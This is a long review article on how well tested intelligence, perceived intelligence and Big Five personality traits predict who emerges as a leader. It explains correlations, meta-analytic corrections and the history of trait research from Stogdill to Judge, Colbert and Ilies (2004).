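# Intelligence and personality as predictors of who becomes a leader: the meta-analytic evidence and what it says about power

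## What leader emergence is and how to read a correlation with it

Leader emergence is psychologists' term for a group coming to treat one of its members as its leader. For about a century, researchers have measured people's abilities and personalities and checked which of them go on to lead. Intelligence test scores predict only modestly who becomes a leader, with a correlation of about .2 to .25 pooled over many studies, even though people tend to name intelligence first when asked what a leader needs. To judge how small that correlation is, readers need to know what the scores are correlated with and what a correlation of that size means.

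### Emergence, effectiveness, office and power

A person emerges as a leader when others choose, nominate or rate that person as one, regardless of how well the person then leads. Acton, Foti and colleagues, in *Putting emergence back in leadership emergence*, describe it as the process by which individuals become influential in the perceptions of others. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* repeats a common definition from 2002, which adds that these others "typically have only limited information about that individual's performance". Strangers who have talked for forty minutes have only limited information about each other, and most voters have only limited information about candidates.

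In a typical study, the participants are strangers. The researcher tests each of them, puts a handful in a room with a task and no appointed leader, and afterwards asks the group members or some observers who led. Psychologists call this a leaderless group discussion. Auvinen, Huhtala and colleagues (2021) complain in *Drivers or Drifters?* that most research on emergence uses this design or something equally artificial. Acton and colleagues quote an earlier researcher's summary of the design, in which people interact and "then magic happens and a leader emerges". They object that the questionnaire at the end records who led but not how that person became the leader.

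Leadership effectiveness is how well someone leads once in the role, measured by ratings or by the group's results. It overlaps only partly with emergence. In *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* (Härtel, Hoch and Back, 2024), 364 people, most of them students, took turns leading short tasks in online groups and then rated one another. Extraversion mattered more in the ratings of emergence, while agreeableness and emotional stability mattered more in the ratings of effectiveness. The same people rated both outcomes within one session, so the study cannot show who would have run a group best over a year. It does show that people distinguish emergence from effectiveness even after a short acquaintance. The review *A theoretical integration of leader emergence and leadership effectiveness* uses the term "over-emergence" for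 one kind of mismatch, in which someone rises further than their effectiveness warrants.

Role occupancy means holding a formal position of leadership, such as manager, officer or minister. Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006), in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy*, measured it by asking male twins from Minnesota which supervisory posts they had held and which professional associations they had helped to lead. They scored the supervisory posts by rank, with seven points for a president, six for a vice-president, and so on down. They warn that someone may hold such a post without being seen as a leader by anyone else. People also get into posts by routes that have little to do with how others judge them. When Auvinen and colleagues asked 1,031 Finnish leaders how they had got their positions, the answers fell into 26 themes. Some of these came down to circumstance, and the paper's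 title calls the leaders who got their positions that way "drifters".

Researchers often use holding a leadership role as a measure of emergence. Arvey and colleagues point out that the 2002 meta-analysis of personality and leadership counted holding a position in high school as emergence, and *Leadership Emergence* (Badura, Galvin and Lee, 2022) reviews informal and formal leaders together. A pooled figure for "emergence" can therefore combine judgments about who led a short discussion with job titles that took twenty years to earn.

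Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Social Hierarchy*, tie power to control over valued resources and distinguish it from status, the respect a person has in the eyes of others. A rating of who led a discussion is much closer to status than to power, because the raters give that person no budget and no authority to hire or dismiss.

Role occupancy, emergence, effectiveness and power don't always go together. Suppose a residents' association elects a chair, but within a month the members wait to hear what the treasurer thinks and then do that. The chair occupies the role, and she emerged as leader on the day of the vote because others chose her. But if a psychologist surveyed the members in the second month, they would name the treasurer, so emergence depends on when it is measured and on whether the study counts ballots or impressions. The members rate the chair's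 effectiveness as poor, though the association's accounts may be in perfect order. Power depends on the rules. If contracts need the chair's signature, she can stop the roof repairs whether or not anyone respects her, and if the treasurer controls the bank account, he has power without being chair. A study that recorded only who was chair would count her as a leader and him as a non-leader.

### The traits on the other side of the correlation

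Tested intelligence is a person's score on a standardised test of cognitive ability. Perceived intelligence is how intelligent other people judge that person to be, and their judgements can have different errors from test scores.

Most researchers describe personality using the Big Five, five broad traits that they usually measure by questionnaire. Extraverted people are assertive, active and energetic around other people. Conscientious people are organised, persistent and dependable. Open people enjoy new ideas and experiences. Agreeable people are sympathetic, kind and warm. Neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety and low or unsteady moods. Many papers report its opposite, emotional stability, so the same finding may appear as a negative correlation in one paper and a positive one in another.

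### What a correlation of .25 looks like

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 through 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (perfect agreement). Correlations are easiest to interpret in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. One standard deviation is 15 points on most IQ scales. If IQ correlates at .25 with ratings of leadership, people who score 15 points above the average IQ will be rated, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation above the average rating. Individual ratings would still vary widely, with a spread among people of the same IQ about 97% as large as the spread among everybody.

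Most readers will find it easier to think about pairs. Pick two people at random: how often is the one who is higher on the trait also higher on leadership? Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, extended to correlations an index that two other psychologists had devised for comparing groups. The answer is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

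with the arcsine in radians. The formula has a simple geometry behind it. Plot every possible pair as a point, with the difference in the trait along one axis and the difference in leadership along the other. If both quantities follow normal curves jointly, the points form an oval cloud, which one can stretch into a round one. Pairs in which the first person has more of the trait then fill half the circle, an angle of π. Pairs in which that person also leads more fill a wedge of that half, and its angle is π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the wedge by the half gives the formula.

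| Correlation | Chance that the person higher on the trait is also higher on leadership | "Variance explained" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| .19 | 56% | 4% |
| .25 | 58% | 6% |
| .33 | 61% | 11% |
| .60 | 70% | 36% |

Correlations of .19 and .25 are typical for tested intelligence, .33 for extraversion, and .60 for perceived intelligence, where the results are much stronger. Wuensch's (2015) teaching note, *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates the scale with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at .40 in data from 1896. If one father is taller than another, his son has a 63% chance of being taller than the other's son. The earlier index, which compares groups, puts the chance that a randomly chosen young man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman at 92%.

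Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite evidence that people find probabilities of this sort easier to understand than the traditional statistics. Wuensch reserves judgement because people "have some funny ideas about probabilities". A coin toss would get half the pairs right, so the baseline is 50% rather than zero, and 58% is eight points better than guessing. The formula assumes that leadership comes in degrees. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone became a manager, many pairs tie and the percentages are only a rough guide.

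The last column of the table gives the square of the correlation, which statisticians call the proportion of variance explained. Variance is the standard deviation squared. If a trait explains 6% of the variance, predictions of everyone's leadership rating from that trait would have 6% as much variance as the ratings themselves. This does not mean that intelligence makes up 6% of leadership or decides 6% of cases. Squaring also makes modest relationships look negligible, because a correlation half as large explains only a quarter as much variance. If sixteen unrelated traits of equal weight completely determined who leads, each would correlate with leadership at .25 and explain about 6% of the variance. A 6% share therefore does not by itself make a trait unimportant, although it does mean that most of the variance is left for other factors to explain.

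"Explained" also misleads because it sounds causal. In the thesis *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, Amari argues that in leadership research, an "effect size" from a correlation violates the definition of an effect because it doesn't capture a causal relation. Test scores would correlate with emergence if intelligence made people lead, but also if a well-off upbringing both raised test scores and gave people the manner of someone in charge.

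### What a meta-analysis does

A small study can miss the true correlation by a wide margin because of chance differences in who took part, which psychologists call sampling error. If the true correlation is .20 everywhere, a study of 50 people will typically miss it by about .14, and results anywhere from just below zero to nearly .5 would be unremarkable. A meta-analysis reduces this error by pooling studies. In the version most common in leadership research, the analyst averages the correlations from all the independent samples, weighting each by its number of participants so that larger samples count more. Reports give the number of samples as k and the total number of people as N. *Personality and Leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024) had k = 120 and N = 32,579 for leader emergence, or about 270 people per sample.

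Besides averaging the correlations, the analyst asks how much they differ from one sample to the next, and how much of that difference sampling error would produce anyway. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) describes sixteen organisations that had each checked how well a clerical test predicted job performance, with samples of between 30 and 323 people. The correlations ranged from .02 to .39, and only half were statistically significant. Read one at a time, the studies seem to disagree, but sampling error accounted for 98% of the variation, and after correction the sixteen fitted a single value of .32, with a standard deviation of only .01. Schmidt helped to invent the method, and this example is unusually tidy. In many other collections of studies, a good deal of variation remains after correction, which suggests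 that the true correlation changes with the setting, the task or the way of measuring.

Meta-analyses can report two kinds of interval, which readers often confuse. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average correlation. A credibility interval describes how widely the true correlations vary around that average, so an 80% credibility interval is the range in which 80% of them are estimated to lie. In an invented example with 30 samples, an average of .25, and a standard deviation of .15 among the true correlations, the 95% confidence interval might run from .19 to .31, and the 80% credibility interval would run from about .06 to .44. Four times as many samples would halve the width of the confidence interval but leave the credibility interval roughly the same. The confidence interval helps a reader judge whether intelligence matters for emergence on the whole, while the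 credibility interval shows what to expect in a particular army or parliament. In this example, that could be anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

### Correcting for error and for narrow samples

Pooling does nothing about measurement error, which biases correlations towards zero in every sample alike. Someone who sits an intelligence test twice gets two different scores, and two observers of the same discussion disagree about who led it. This randomness adds spread to both measures and adds nothing to what they share. Psychologists express the quality of a measure as its reliability, the proportion of the variance in scores that is not random error. The correction for unreliability divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

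ρ = r / √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the leadership measure)

In the 2004 meta-analysis of intelligence and leadership by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, for example, the raw average correlation was .17, and the reliabilities of the two measures were .88 and .77. The product of the reliabilities is .678, and dividing .17 by its square root, .823, gives a corrected correlation of .21. The correction raises the chance that the more intelligent of two people also ranks higher on leadership from 55% to 57%.

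That is a mild adjustment, because both measures were fairly reliable. In the clerical example, the step from .20 to .32 requires a product of reliabilities of only about .39, so the corrected figure depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the error. The corrected correlation estimates how closely the underlying trait goes with underlying leadership, which is the right quantity for a theory of why people emerge as leaders. Anyone forecasting a group's choice from actual test scores has to use the raw correlation, because those scores contain measurement error.

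The other correction deals with range restriction, a narrower spread of the trait in the sample than in the population. Height would predict little about success at basketball among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. Something similar happens to intelligence when the participants are university students, as 87% of those in the experiment by Härtel and colleagues were: a study of test scores in such a group would have few low scorers to compare with the high ones. Arvey and colleagues drew their twins from a register of Minnesota births, which largely avoids the problem. Where it does arise, and where the selection worked directly on the trait, the standard formula is

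ρ = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

in which U is the standard deviation in the population divided by the standard deviation in the sample. Say that a set of officer cadets has an IQ spread of 12 points where the general population has 15. Then U is 1.25, and a correlation of .21 among the cadets becomes .26 for the population at large. If the spreads are equal, U is 1 and the formula returns the correlation unchanged.

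Many old studies never reported the spread of scores in their samples, so the analyst has to borrow a value of U from studies that did. Psychologists still dispute how far to trust such corrections. Some meta-analyses of leadership correct only for unreliability, while others also correct for range restriction, and two published correlations may differ by .05 for this reason alone.

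## How the study of leaders' traits was abandoned and taken up again

Before methods for pooling and correcting correlations reached leadership research in the 1980s, reviewers read the studies one at a time and tallied which traits had distinguished leaders from other people. Most psychologists found the results discouraging, and from about 1950 textbooks taught that leaders do not differ reliably from others. Part of the evidence that later revived the study of traits came from reanalysing those same studies.

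### From heroes to a list of 79 traits

The idea that leaders are a special sort of person is older than psychology. The historian Thomas Carlyle made it famous in the 1840s with his lectures on heroes, and Francis Galton added in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that such people inherit their gifts. Zaccaro points out in *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership* (2007) that this would mean nobody can learn to lead.

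Lewis Terman brought the question of leaders' traits into psychology in 1904 with a study of leadership among schoolchildren. He later created the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, and in the First World War American psychologists applied his methods to soldiers. Lord, Day and colleagues, in *Leadership in Applied Psychology* (2017), describe some of the research that followed. Professors at Reed College rated the intelligence and leadership of students who were entering the military, and the two ratings correlated at .52. Because the professors gave both ratings, a good general impression of a student could have raised both. In 1924, two other psychologists concluded from a study of business success that, above a certain minimum, extra intelligence mattered less than several personality traits.

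The number of candidate traits soon became unmanageable. Bird listed 79 in 1940, drawn from about 20 studies. A year later Murphy wrote that "leadership does not reside in a person", and in 1947 Jenkins, who reviewed mainly military studies, found no trait or group of traits that distinguished leaders from followers. According to *The Social Scientific Study of Leadership*, reviewers in the 1940s found correlations as high as .50, but other researchers seldom replicated them, a pattern that sampling error in small studies would produce.

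### What Stogdill and Mann found

Psychologists usually blame two reviews for the abandonment of research on leaders' traits. Ralph Stogdill published the first in 1948. According to Tallinn University's *Research on Leadership Traits*, it covered more than 124 studies from 1904 to 1947 and found that leaders differed from other group members in eight qualities: intelligence, alertness, insight, responsibility, initiative, persistence, self-confidence and sociability. The differences were small and inconsistent. The University of Kentucky's *Chapter 10*, part of a textbook on small groups, says the correlations were rarely higher than .25. According to *Leadership Research and Theory*, a few traits, most notably intelligence, reliably separated leaders from followers about 35% of the time.

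A trait with a real and constant relationship to leadership could easily produce a success rate of only 35%. Researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In a study of 40 people, a correlation has to reach about .31 to be significant. If the true correlation were .25 in every group ever studied, only about one such study in three would find a significant result, and a reviewer who counted successes would report that the trait usually fails to predict leadership.

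In 1959 Richard Mann reviewed research on personality in small groups. He examined more than 1,400 findings, according to Tallinn University's *Leadership Attributes*, and linked leadership to intelligence, masculinity, adjustment, dominance, extraversion and conservatism. Intelligence had the highest median correlation, about .25, and no single correlation for it was above .50. For most of the other traits the median was closer to .15. The modern pooled estimate for tested intelligence, .2 to .25, is no higher than Mann's median.

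Neither reviewer said that traits do not matter. Stogdill wrote that those who lead in one situation "may not necessarily be leaders" in others, and people have quoted that sentence ever since. Zaccaro knows of nobody who has quoted the next lines, in which Stogdill asked whether leadership must then be haphazard and unpredictable and answered "Not at all". He added that the studies that best showed the influence of the situation also gave the strongest evidence that patterns of leading and not leading are "persistent and relatively stable". Mann thought that a number of relationships between personality and leadership status "appear to be well established".

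Textbooks went on teaching that traits don't matter. In 1987, Baron and Byrne still told students that leaders "do not differ from followers in clear and easily recognized ways". The University of Kentucky textbook squares a correlation of .25 to get 6% of the variance, calls that far too small to have any practical value, and concludes that personality traits do not predict leadership. That pessimism comes mostly from squaring the correlation. With a correlation of .25, the higher scorer in a pair of people still has a 58 to 42 advantage, which is real but a poor basis for picking one officer.

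Intellectual fashion also contributed to the move away from traits. Zaccaro connects the change to the social psychologists who began studying leadership in the 1930s and 1940s. They followed Kurt Lewin, who held that behaviour depends on both the person and the environment, but they mostly studied the environment. Stogdill was by then part of a programme at Ohio State University that aimed "to discover what leaders do", rather than who they are. Industrial psychologists, who had to select managers, never entirely stopped measuring traits. At the telephone company AT&T, researchers assessed 422 people, followed their careers for 20 years, and linked intelligence, among other attributes, to the level a person reached.

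This history comes largely from people with a stake in it. Zaccaro took part in the 1983 reanalysis that helped revive the study of traits, and Robert Lord, first author of the 2017 history, led the 1986 meta-analysis. On Stogdill, at least, the passage Zaccaro quotes is clear enough.

### Moving people between groups

Researchers can check Stogdill's claim about leaders in one situation not leading in another with a rotation design. In the first round, groups hold a leaderless discussion, and the members then rate or rank one another on leadership. The researchers next put everyone with new companions, give them a different kind of task, and collect the ratings again. After several rounds, each person has leadership scores from different groups and tasks. If leading depends on the person, the same people will keep scoring near the top, but if it depends on the situation, scores from one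 round will poorly predict scores in the next.

The rotation has to change both people's companions and their task. Someone who stays in the same group may keep leading because the others are shy, and someone who repeats the same task may keep leading because they happen to be good at it. With 25 people in groups of five, the rotation can run for six rounds before anyone has to meet the same person twice.

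In 1949, Carter and Nixon tested whether the same high-school students led in different tasks. Pairs of students plotted data on a graph, sorted cards and proofread (the clerical task), and built a scaffold (the mechanical task). Observers judged who led, and the researchers also counted suggestions on tape recordings. According to the University of Kentucky textbook, leadership in the graph and clerical tasks correlated at .48, in the clerical and mechanical tasks at .38, and in the graph and mechanical tasks at only .18. School administrators had expected far more consistency. Their advance ratings of the same students for the three tasks correlated at .90.

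Barnlund's 1962 experiment came closer to the full design. He randomly assigned 25 people to groups that worked on six kinds of task: motor, artistic, mathematical, literary, social and spatial. After each task, members nominated leaders for another round of similar work, and Barnlund correlated people's standing as leaders across the tasks. He concluded that leadership depended on the situation, and for two decades psychologists cited the experiment as evidence against trait explanations of leadership.

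David Kenny and Stephen Zaccaro reanalysed Barnlund's data in 1983 with better statistical models and came to the opposite conclusion. They estimated that between 49% and 82% of the variance in leader emergence belonged to the person. The simplest version of the reasoning treats a leadership score in any one round as a sum:

score = P + S

P is whatever the person carries from group to group, and S is everything peculiar to one round, including luck and errors in the ratings. The stable share is the variance of P divided by the variance of the whole score. Any two rounds have only P in common, so the correlation between them equals the stable share without being squared. Shares of 49% and 82% therefore correspond to correlations of .49 and .82. At those correlations, if two people are compared, the one who led more in one group would also lead more in another group, on another task, between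 66% and 81% of the time.

On this reading, Carter and Nixon's correlation of .48 already meant that nearly half the variance was stable between two of their tasks, though their correlation of .18 meant much less. Part of the old disagreement was over how to interpret a correlation of about .48. People who looked for the same leader every time saw it as a failure, as did people who squared it and got .23.

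Kenny and Zaccaro's estimate shows that something about the person persists, but not what it is. The estimate covers everything people bring with them, which could be intelligence or extraversion, but also height, a loud voice, an expensive education or a habit of speaking first. Kenny and Zaccaro doubted that it was a traditional personality trait and guessed that it was an ability to sense what a group wants and adjust to it.

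The estimate limits how well any trait could predict leadership. A measure that captured P perfectly would correlate with leadership in a single round at the square root of the stable share, which is .70 if that share is 49% and .91 if it is 82%. Tested intelligence correlates at only around .25. It therefore explains about 6% of the variance in who leads, which is roughly an eighth of the stable part at the lower figure and a thirteenth at the higher one. These fractions are rough because the figures come from different sets of studies, but they leave much of the stable part for other traits to explain.

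A few researchers have since combined rotation with tests of particular traits. In the Virginia Tech thesis *Investigating the role of personal attributes in leadership emergence*, 173 undergraduates worked on a competitive task and then, with different group members, on a cooperative one. Dominance and intelligence were consistently related to leadership. The thesis covers only two tasks and one student population, but it identifies part of what persists in leadership when the task and group change.

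The stable share also appears to shrink over longer periods and outside the laboratory. In a study of leadership activity among 572 women, whose abstract is reproduced in the blog post *Are leadership skills transferable*, only about 20% of the variance across areas of activity and periods was due to the person. A laboratory group needs a leader within minutes, and everyone present is available. Elsewhere, a person may have no opening to fill or no time for the job, which would lower the figure even if the person had not changed. The range of 49% to 82%, from one experiment with 25 people, is therefore a poor guide to how consistently anyone leads over a lifetime.

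### Being seen as a leader

Three years after the reanalysis, Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger published *A Meta-Analysis of the Relation Between Personality Traits and Leadership Perceptions* (1986). They argued that psychologists had misread Stogdill and Mann. Both reviews were about who emerges as a leader in groups that have no formal one. Mann's measures, for instance, were ratings by peers or observers, and nominations by group members. Yet textbook writers cited the reviews as evidence about how well leaders perform. Lord, De Vader and Alliger partly blamed Mann's title, which referred to personality and "performance in small groups".

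A trait may predict who is seen as a leader better than it predicts how well the leader's group performs. A group's results also depend on its resources, its rivals and its luck, so the leader's intelligence might have little effect on them. Lord and his co-authors reasoned that people have an idea of what leaders are like and recognise as leaders those who match it, so the traits in that idea should predict fairly strongly who is seen as a leader.

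They tested this with validity generalisation, a method of pooling and correcting correlations that Schmidt and Hunter introduced in 1977 for employment tests. They had 18 correlations for intelligence. The average was .38, according to the University of Kentucky textbook, and it was .50 after correction. If two people were picked at random, the more intelligent one would rank higher on leadership 62% of the time based on the uncorrected average, and 67% based on the corrected one.

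Other traits were much more weakly correlated with leadership perceptions than intelligence was. The corrected correlation was about .34 for masculinity-femininity, which questionnaires of the period scored from interests and attitudes that people thought typical of men or women. It was about .25 for both extraversion and adjustment, an older name for something like emotional stability, and about .13 for dominance. Lord, De Vader and Alliger singled out intelligence, masculinity-femininity and dominance as significantly related to leadership perceptions. A small correlation can be significant when a larger one is not, because significance also depends on the amount of data. Masculinity may be on the list more because people of that era expected it of leaders than because leaders need it.

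The other main finding was that methodological factors, including sampling error, could account for most of the scatter in the results. Stogdill's readers had taken that scatter as a sign that each situation calls for its own kind of leader. Lord and his colleagues suggested that theories of leadership perception might not need to include the situation at all. Eighteen correlations are too few to support that suggestion. A meta-analysis that small can easily miss real differences between settings, because it has little scatter to study and most of that is noise.

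In 2004, Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled many more samples and found corrected correlations of .21 to .27, well below the .50 reported in 1986. The size of the 1986 correction was one reason for caution. It raised the correlation from .38 to .50 by dividing by .76, and Lord and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 history that such corrections can overshoot the true value. The distinction between being seen as a leader and performing well as one has lasted better than the estimate. A 2002 meta-analysis of the Big Five used it again and found that personality predicted emergence better than effectiveness.

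### Zaccaro's case for combinations

By 2007 researchers had accepted the study of traits again, but most still correlated traits with leadership one at a time, or added up their separate contributions. Zaccaro thought these methods would always understate the influence of traits. He argued that high intelligence may help a leader define a problem and find a solution, but it does not make the leader more effective without the social capacities to put the solution into practice. Moss had made a similar suggestion in 1931.

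Suppose, for example, that intelligence correlates with emergence at .50 among the more socially skilled half of a population and not at all among the other half, and that the two halves have the same averages and spreads on both measures. A researcher who tested everybody together would find a correlation of .25, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that intelligence matters a little for everyone. Ghiselli also reported in 1963 that leaders with very high or very low intelligence were less effective, and a correlation would miss much of a curved pattern like that because it measures only straight-line relationships.

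Zaccaro's best example of a combination is a study by Kemp and colleagues of military officers in a three-day decision-making exercise. It measured the officers' ability to monitor their own thinking, their tolerance of ambiguity, and their social intelligence. Officers who scored high on all three performed better, while those who were low on one or two did no better than those who were low on all three. If the attributes were unrelated and the researchers had split each at the median, only one officer in eight would have scored high on all three, so the result would rest on a small part of the sample. The study was a conference poster, and it measured performance rather than who emerged as a leader. Smith and Foti's *A Pattern Approach to the Study of Leader Emergence* (1998) is more relevant because it measured emergence, and Zaccaro reports a similar pattern there.

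He also distinguished attributes by how directly they affect the outcome. In his model, intelligence and personality are distal attributes, which help people acquire proximal attributes, such as expertise and skill at solving problems or reading others. These affect how a person leads, which in turn affects emergence, effectiveness and promotion. Which skills matter most depends on the situation. The correlation between the first and last steps in such a chain can be weak even when each step correlates strongly with the next. If intelligence correlated at .60 with skill, skill at .60 with leading behaviour, and behaviour at .60 with emergence, and if intelligence affected emergence only through these steps, it would correlate with emergence at only .22.

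Zaccaro acknowledged that researchers had done little to test many of the links in his model. His definition of leader traits also blurs the distinction that Lord, De Vader and Alliger had drawn between becoming a leader and leading well. He defines these traits by their contribution to effectiveness and applies the same definition to emergence. He assumes that what makes people lead well should also get them chosen, though he leaves it to future research to find out whether the same attributes predict both. Social skill may well be what turns a clever officer's plan into a good result, but most of the evidence Zaccaro cites for combinations of traits does not address whether a group of strangers would pick that officer as their leader.

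## Intelligence as tested and intelligence as others see it

Groups are somewhat more likely to treat their more intelligent members as leaders. The best estimate of this effect comes from *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), which pooled far more evidence than any earlier study and reported leader emergence and effectiveness separately. It also found that leadership was much more strongly correlated with other people's opinions of someone's intelligence than with intelligence test scores.

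### What 151 samples show

Judge and colleagues looked for studies that had correlated a measure of intelligence with a measure of leadership. They found 151 independent samples in 96 sources, 57 of them unpublished, with 40,652 people. Including unpublished work matters because journals tend to prefer striking results, so an average of published studies alone can be too high. According to the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), the studies dated from after the Second World War, and nearly 95% used pencil-and-paper tests.

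The analysts distinguished leader emergence from leader effectiveness. Within effectiveness, they separated ratings of the leader from the performance of the leader's group, which they treated as an objective measure.

Across all the samples, correcting for measurement error raised the correlation from .17 to .21, and a further correction for range restriction raised it to .27. By the formula given earlier, the second correction implies that IQ in the typical sample had a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, compared with 15 in the general population. That is plausible if many of the participants were students, officers or managers, who had already been selected partly for ability.

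The 80% credibility interval ran from .05 to .48. In about one setting in ten, the true correlation would be below .05, and the more intelligent of two people would rank higher on leadership at most 52% of the time. In another one in ten, the correlation would be above .48, and the more intelligent person would rank higher at least 66% of the time. Intelligence seems to help a little almost everywhere, but the average correlation is a poor guide to any particular setting.

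| Measure of intelligence | Measure of leadership | Samples | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation | Chance that the higher of two people on one measure is also higher on the other (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Emergence, as others saw it | 65 | .19 | .25 | 56% |
| Test | Performance of the leader's group | 14 | .25 | .33 | 58% |
| Other people's judgement | Emergence, as others saw it | 9 | .60 | .65 | 70% |

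Tested intelligence predicted group performance better than it predicted who was seen as a leader, which is at odds with the 1986 argument by Lord, De Vader and Alliger that traits are better at predicting the latter. Its corrected correlation with ratings of effectiveness was lower than both, at .17. Fourteen samples are too few to support a firm conclusion, and across all their data Judge and colleagues found that intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceptual measures of leadership. But the correlation with group performance may be higher because, when a task has a right answer, a clever leader can improve the group's score by working it out, even if the others give someone else the credit.

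Judge concluded that being intelligent "does help a leader" but is not enough. He also wondered whether high intelligence could be a handicap, and mentioned Jimmy Carter, an engineer known for getting lost in detail. One president can't settle the question, and neither can the pooled correlation, because it would miss a curved relationship.

### Why the estimate fell by half

Judge and colleagues concluded that the relationship between intelligence and leadership was "considerably lower than previously thought". The previous estimate, from 1986, was a corrected correlation of .50. Several differences between the two analyses could have contributed to the drop.

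Differences in the statistical corrections explain only a small part of the gap between the 1986 estimate and the later one. With the reliabilities that Judge and colleagues used, the raw average of .38 from 1986 would have been corrected to .46 instead of .50. The later analysis also included effectiveness, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because its raw correlation for emergence alone was only .19, half the 1986 figure.

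Chance is probably not enough to explain the gap of .19, though it is a more plausible explanation because the 1986 average rested on only 18 correlations. If those samples had about 60 people each, sampling error and real differences between settings would together typically shift an average of 18 correlations by about .04.

That leaves the choice of studies. Prüfer notes in *Emergence of Leadership* (2019) that Lord and his co-authors used the data from Mann's 1959 review. Yet Mann's median correlation for intelligence was only about .25, which suggests that their 18 correlations were an unusually favourable selection from that literature. The 2004 collection is the better guide because it is larger and more varied and includes unpublished sources.

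### Stress and directive leaders

Lord and his co-authors had suggested that theories of leadership perception might not need to include the situation. The wide credibility interval in the 2004 meta-analysis counts against that. Judge and colleagues tested whether two features of the situation explained some of the variation. They took both from cognitive resource theory, which the psychologist Fred Fiedler developed in the 1980s to explain why leaders' intelligence so often failed to predict their performance.

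Fiedler proposed that a leader's intelligence benefits a group only if the leader can apply it to the task and the group acts on the result. Stress makes intelligence harder to apply, because a leader who is worrying about a hostile boss has less attention left for the problem and falls back on experience. Whether the group acts on the leader's thinking depends partly on how directive the leader is, meaning how ready to tell others what to do. For example, two equally clever expedition leaders might both work out the safest route. One announces it, and the party takes it. The other asks for everyone's views and follows the majority, so the party does no better than it would have under a duller leader.

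The results fit the theory. Intelligence correlated with leadership at .33 when leaders were under little stress and at −.04, practically zero, when they were under a lot of stress. Intelligence also mattered more among directive leaders.

Few studies measured stress or directiveness, so these figures are much less reliable than the overall average. The comparison is also between different studies. Leaders under severe stress may have had different jobs, tasks and kinds of followers from the relaxed ones, and any of these could have produced the difference. Cognitive resource theory is about how well leaders perform, so it gives no reason to think that a frightened group would overlook its most intelligent member when choosing a leader. If stress also weakened the link between intelligence and becoming a leader, studies of low-stakes laboratory discussions would overstate how much intelligence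 matters in a crisis.

### What researchers have found since 2004

No later meta-analysis appears to have replaced the 2004 estimate for tested intelligence and emergence, as the larger reviews since then have mostly asked other questions. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) examined intelligence as a predictor of leaders' effectiveness, and *Great man or great myth* also deals with effectiveness. Ensari, Riggio and colleagues (2011) did study emergence in *Who emerges as a leader?*, which pooled 45 studies of leaderless group discussions, and they named extraversion and authoritarian personality as the most notable predictors. Javalagi and colleagues updated the evidence for the Big Five, but not for intelligence. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a research review, still puts the correlation between intelligence and leadership at around .20,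 based on the existing meta-analyses.

Individual studies since 2004 have had mixed results. Prüfer's is the most useful on emergence because she measured leadership from behaviour rather than from anyone's impression of who led. She put students into groups of four, with 392 students in one study and 380 in another, and had them estimate quantities such as a person's height or decide how to survive in the wilderness. General intelligence predicted both how often each person tried to lead and how often the others followed. The link between intelligence and emergence is therefore not just a product of people giving high questionnaire ratings to whoever seemed bright.

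Studies of people at work have found weaker correlations. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* looked at people who were already leaders and found that tested ability correlated at .14 with the level they had reached, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Ability correlated at .22 with income and at .24 with supervisors' ratings of performance. Range restriction is likely, since people who become leaders have usually passed some selection for ability.

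*Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability* reports that none of five ability tests had a significant effect on leadership status when education, employment status and trait emotional intelligence (how well people believe they handle emotions) were held constant. Intelligence helps people through education, which in turn helps them into leading positions. Holding education constant removes that part of intelligence's influence, so the result doesn't show that intelligence is irrelevant to who becomes a manager. An earlier study with the same tests, which controlled only for age and gender, found that all five predicted management level.

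The estimate should stay close to .19, or .25 after correction. But this evidence suggests that it applies mainly to small groups, and that estimates for rank in an organisation depend a good deal on who is in the sample and what the analyst holds constant.

### How well people judge each other's intelligence

The correlation of .60 for perceived intelligence comes from only nine samples, but it is so far above .19 that the small number of samples is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Judge and colleagues took it as support for the 1986 argument about matching people's idea of a leader, known in psychology as implicit leadership theory. On this view, looking clever helps a person become a leader. How much looking clever differs from being clever depends on how accurately people judge intelligence.

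Strangers can judge people's intelligence to some extent from short videos. For *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, researchers filmed 600 people in 15 short episodes, and strangers' inferences from the videos strongly predicted the people's test scores. In *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive in videos*, Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021) gave 88 young men a set of intelligence tests and filmed them reading difficult newspaper headlines aloud, miming a word and trying to make the experimenter laugh. Women who had never met the men then watched the videos and rated their intelligence. The average rating correlated with the test results at .34, compared with about .22 for a single woman's rating, because averaging partly cancels out the raters' individual mistakes.

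Live conversation was less revealing. In a second study by Driebe and colleagues, 763 psychology students went on three-minute speed dates, and their partners' ratings of their intelligence correlated at only .12 with their scores on a vocabulary test. A vocabulary test covers only part of intelligence, and students on one course probably vary less in intelligence than people in general, so .12 may be too low for other groups. Longer acquaintance does not seem to make such ratings much more accurate. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of .29 between people's measured intelligence and the ratings of those who knew them.

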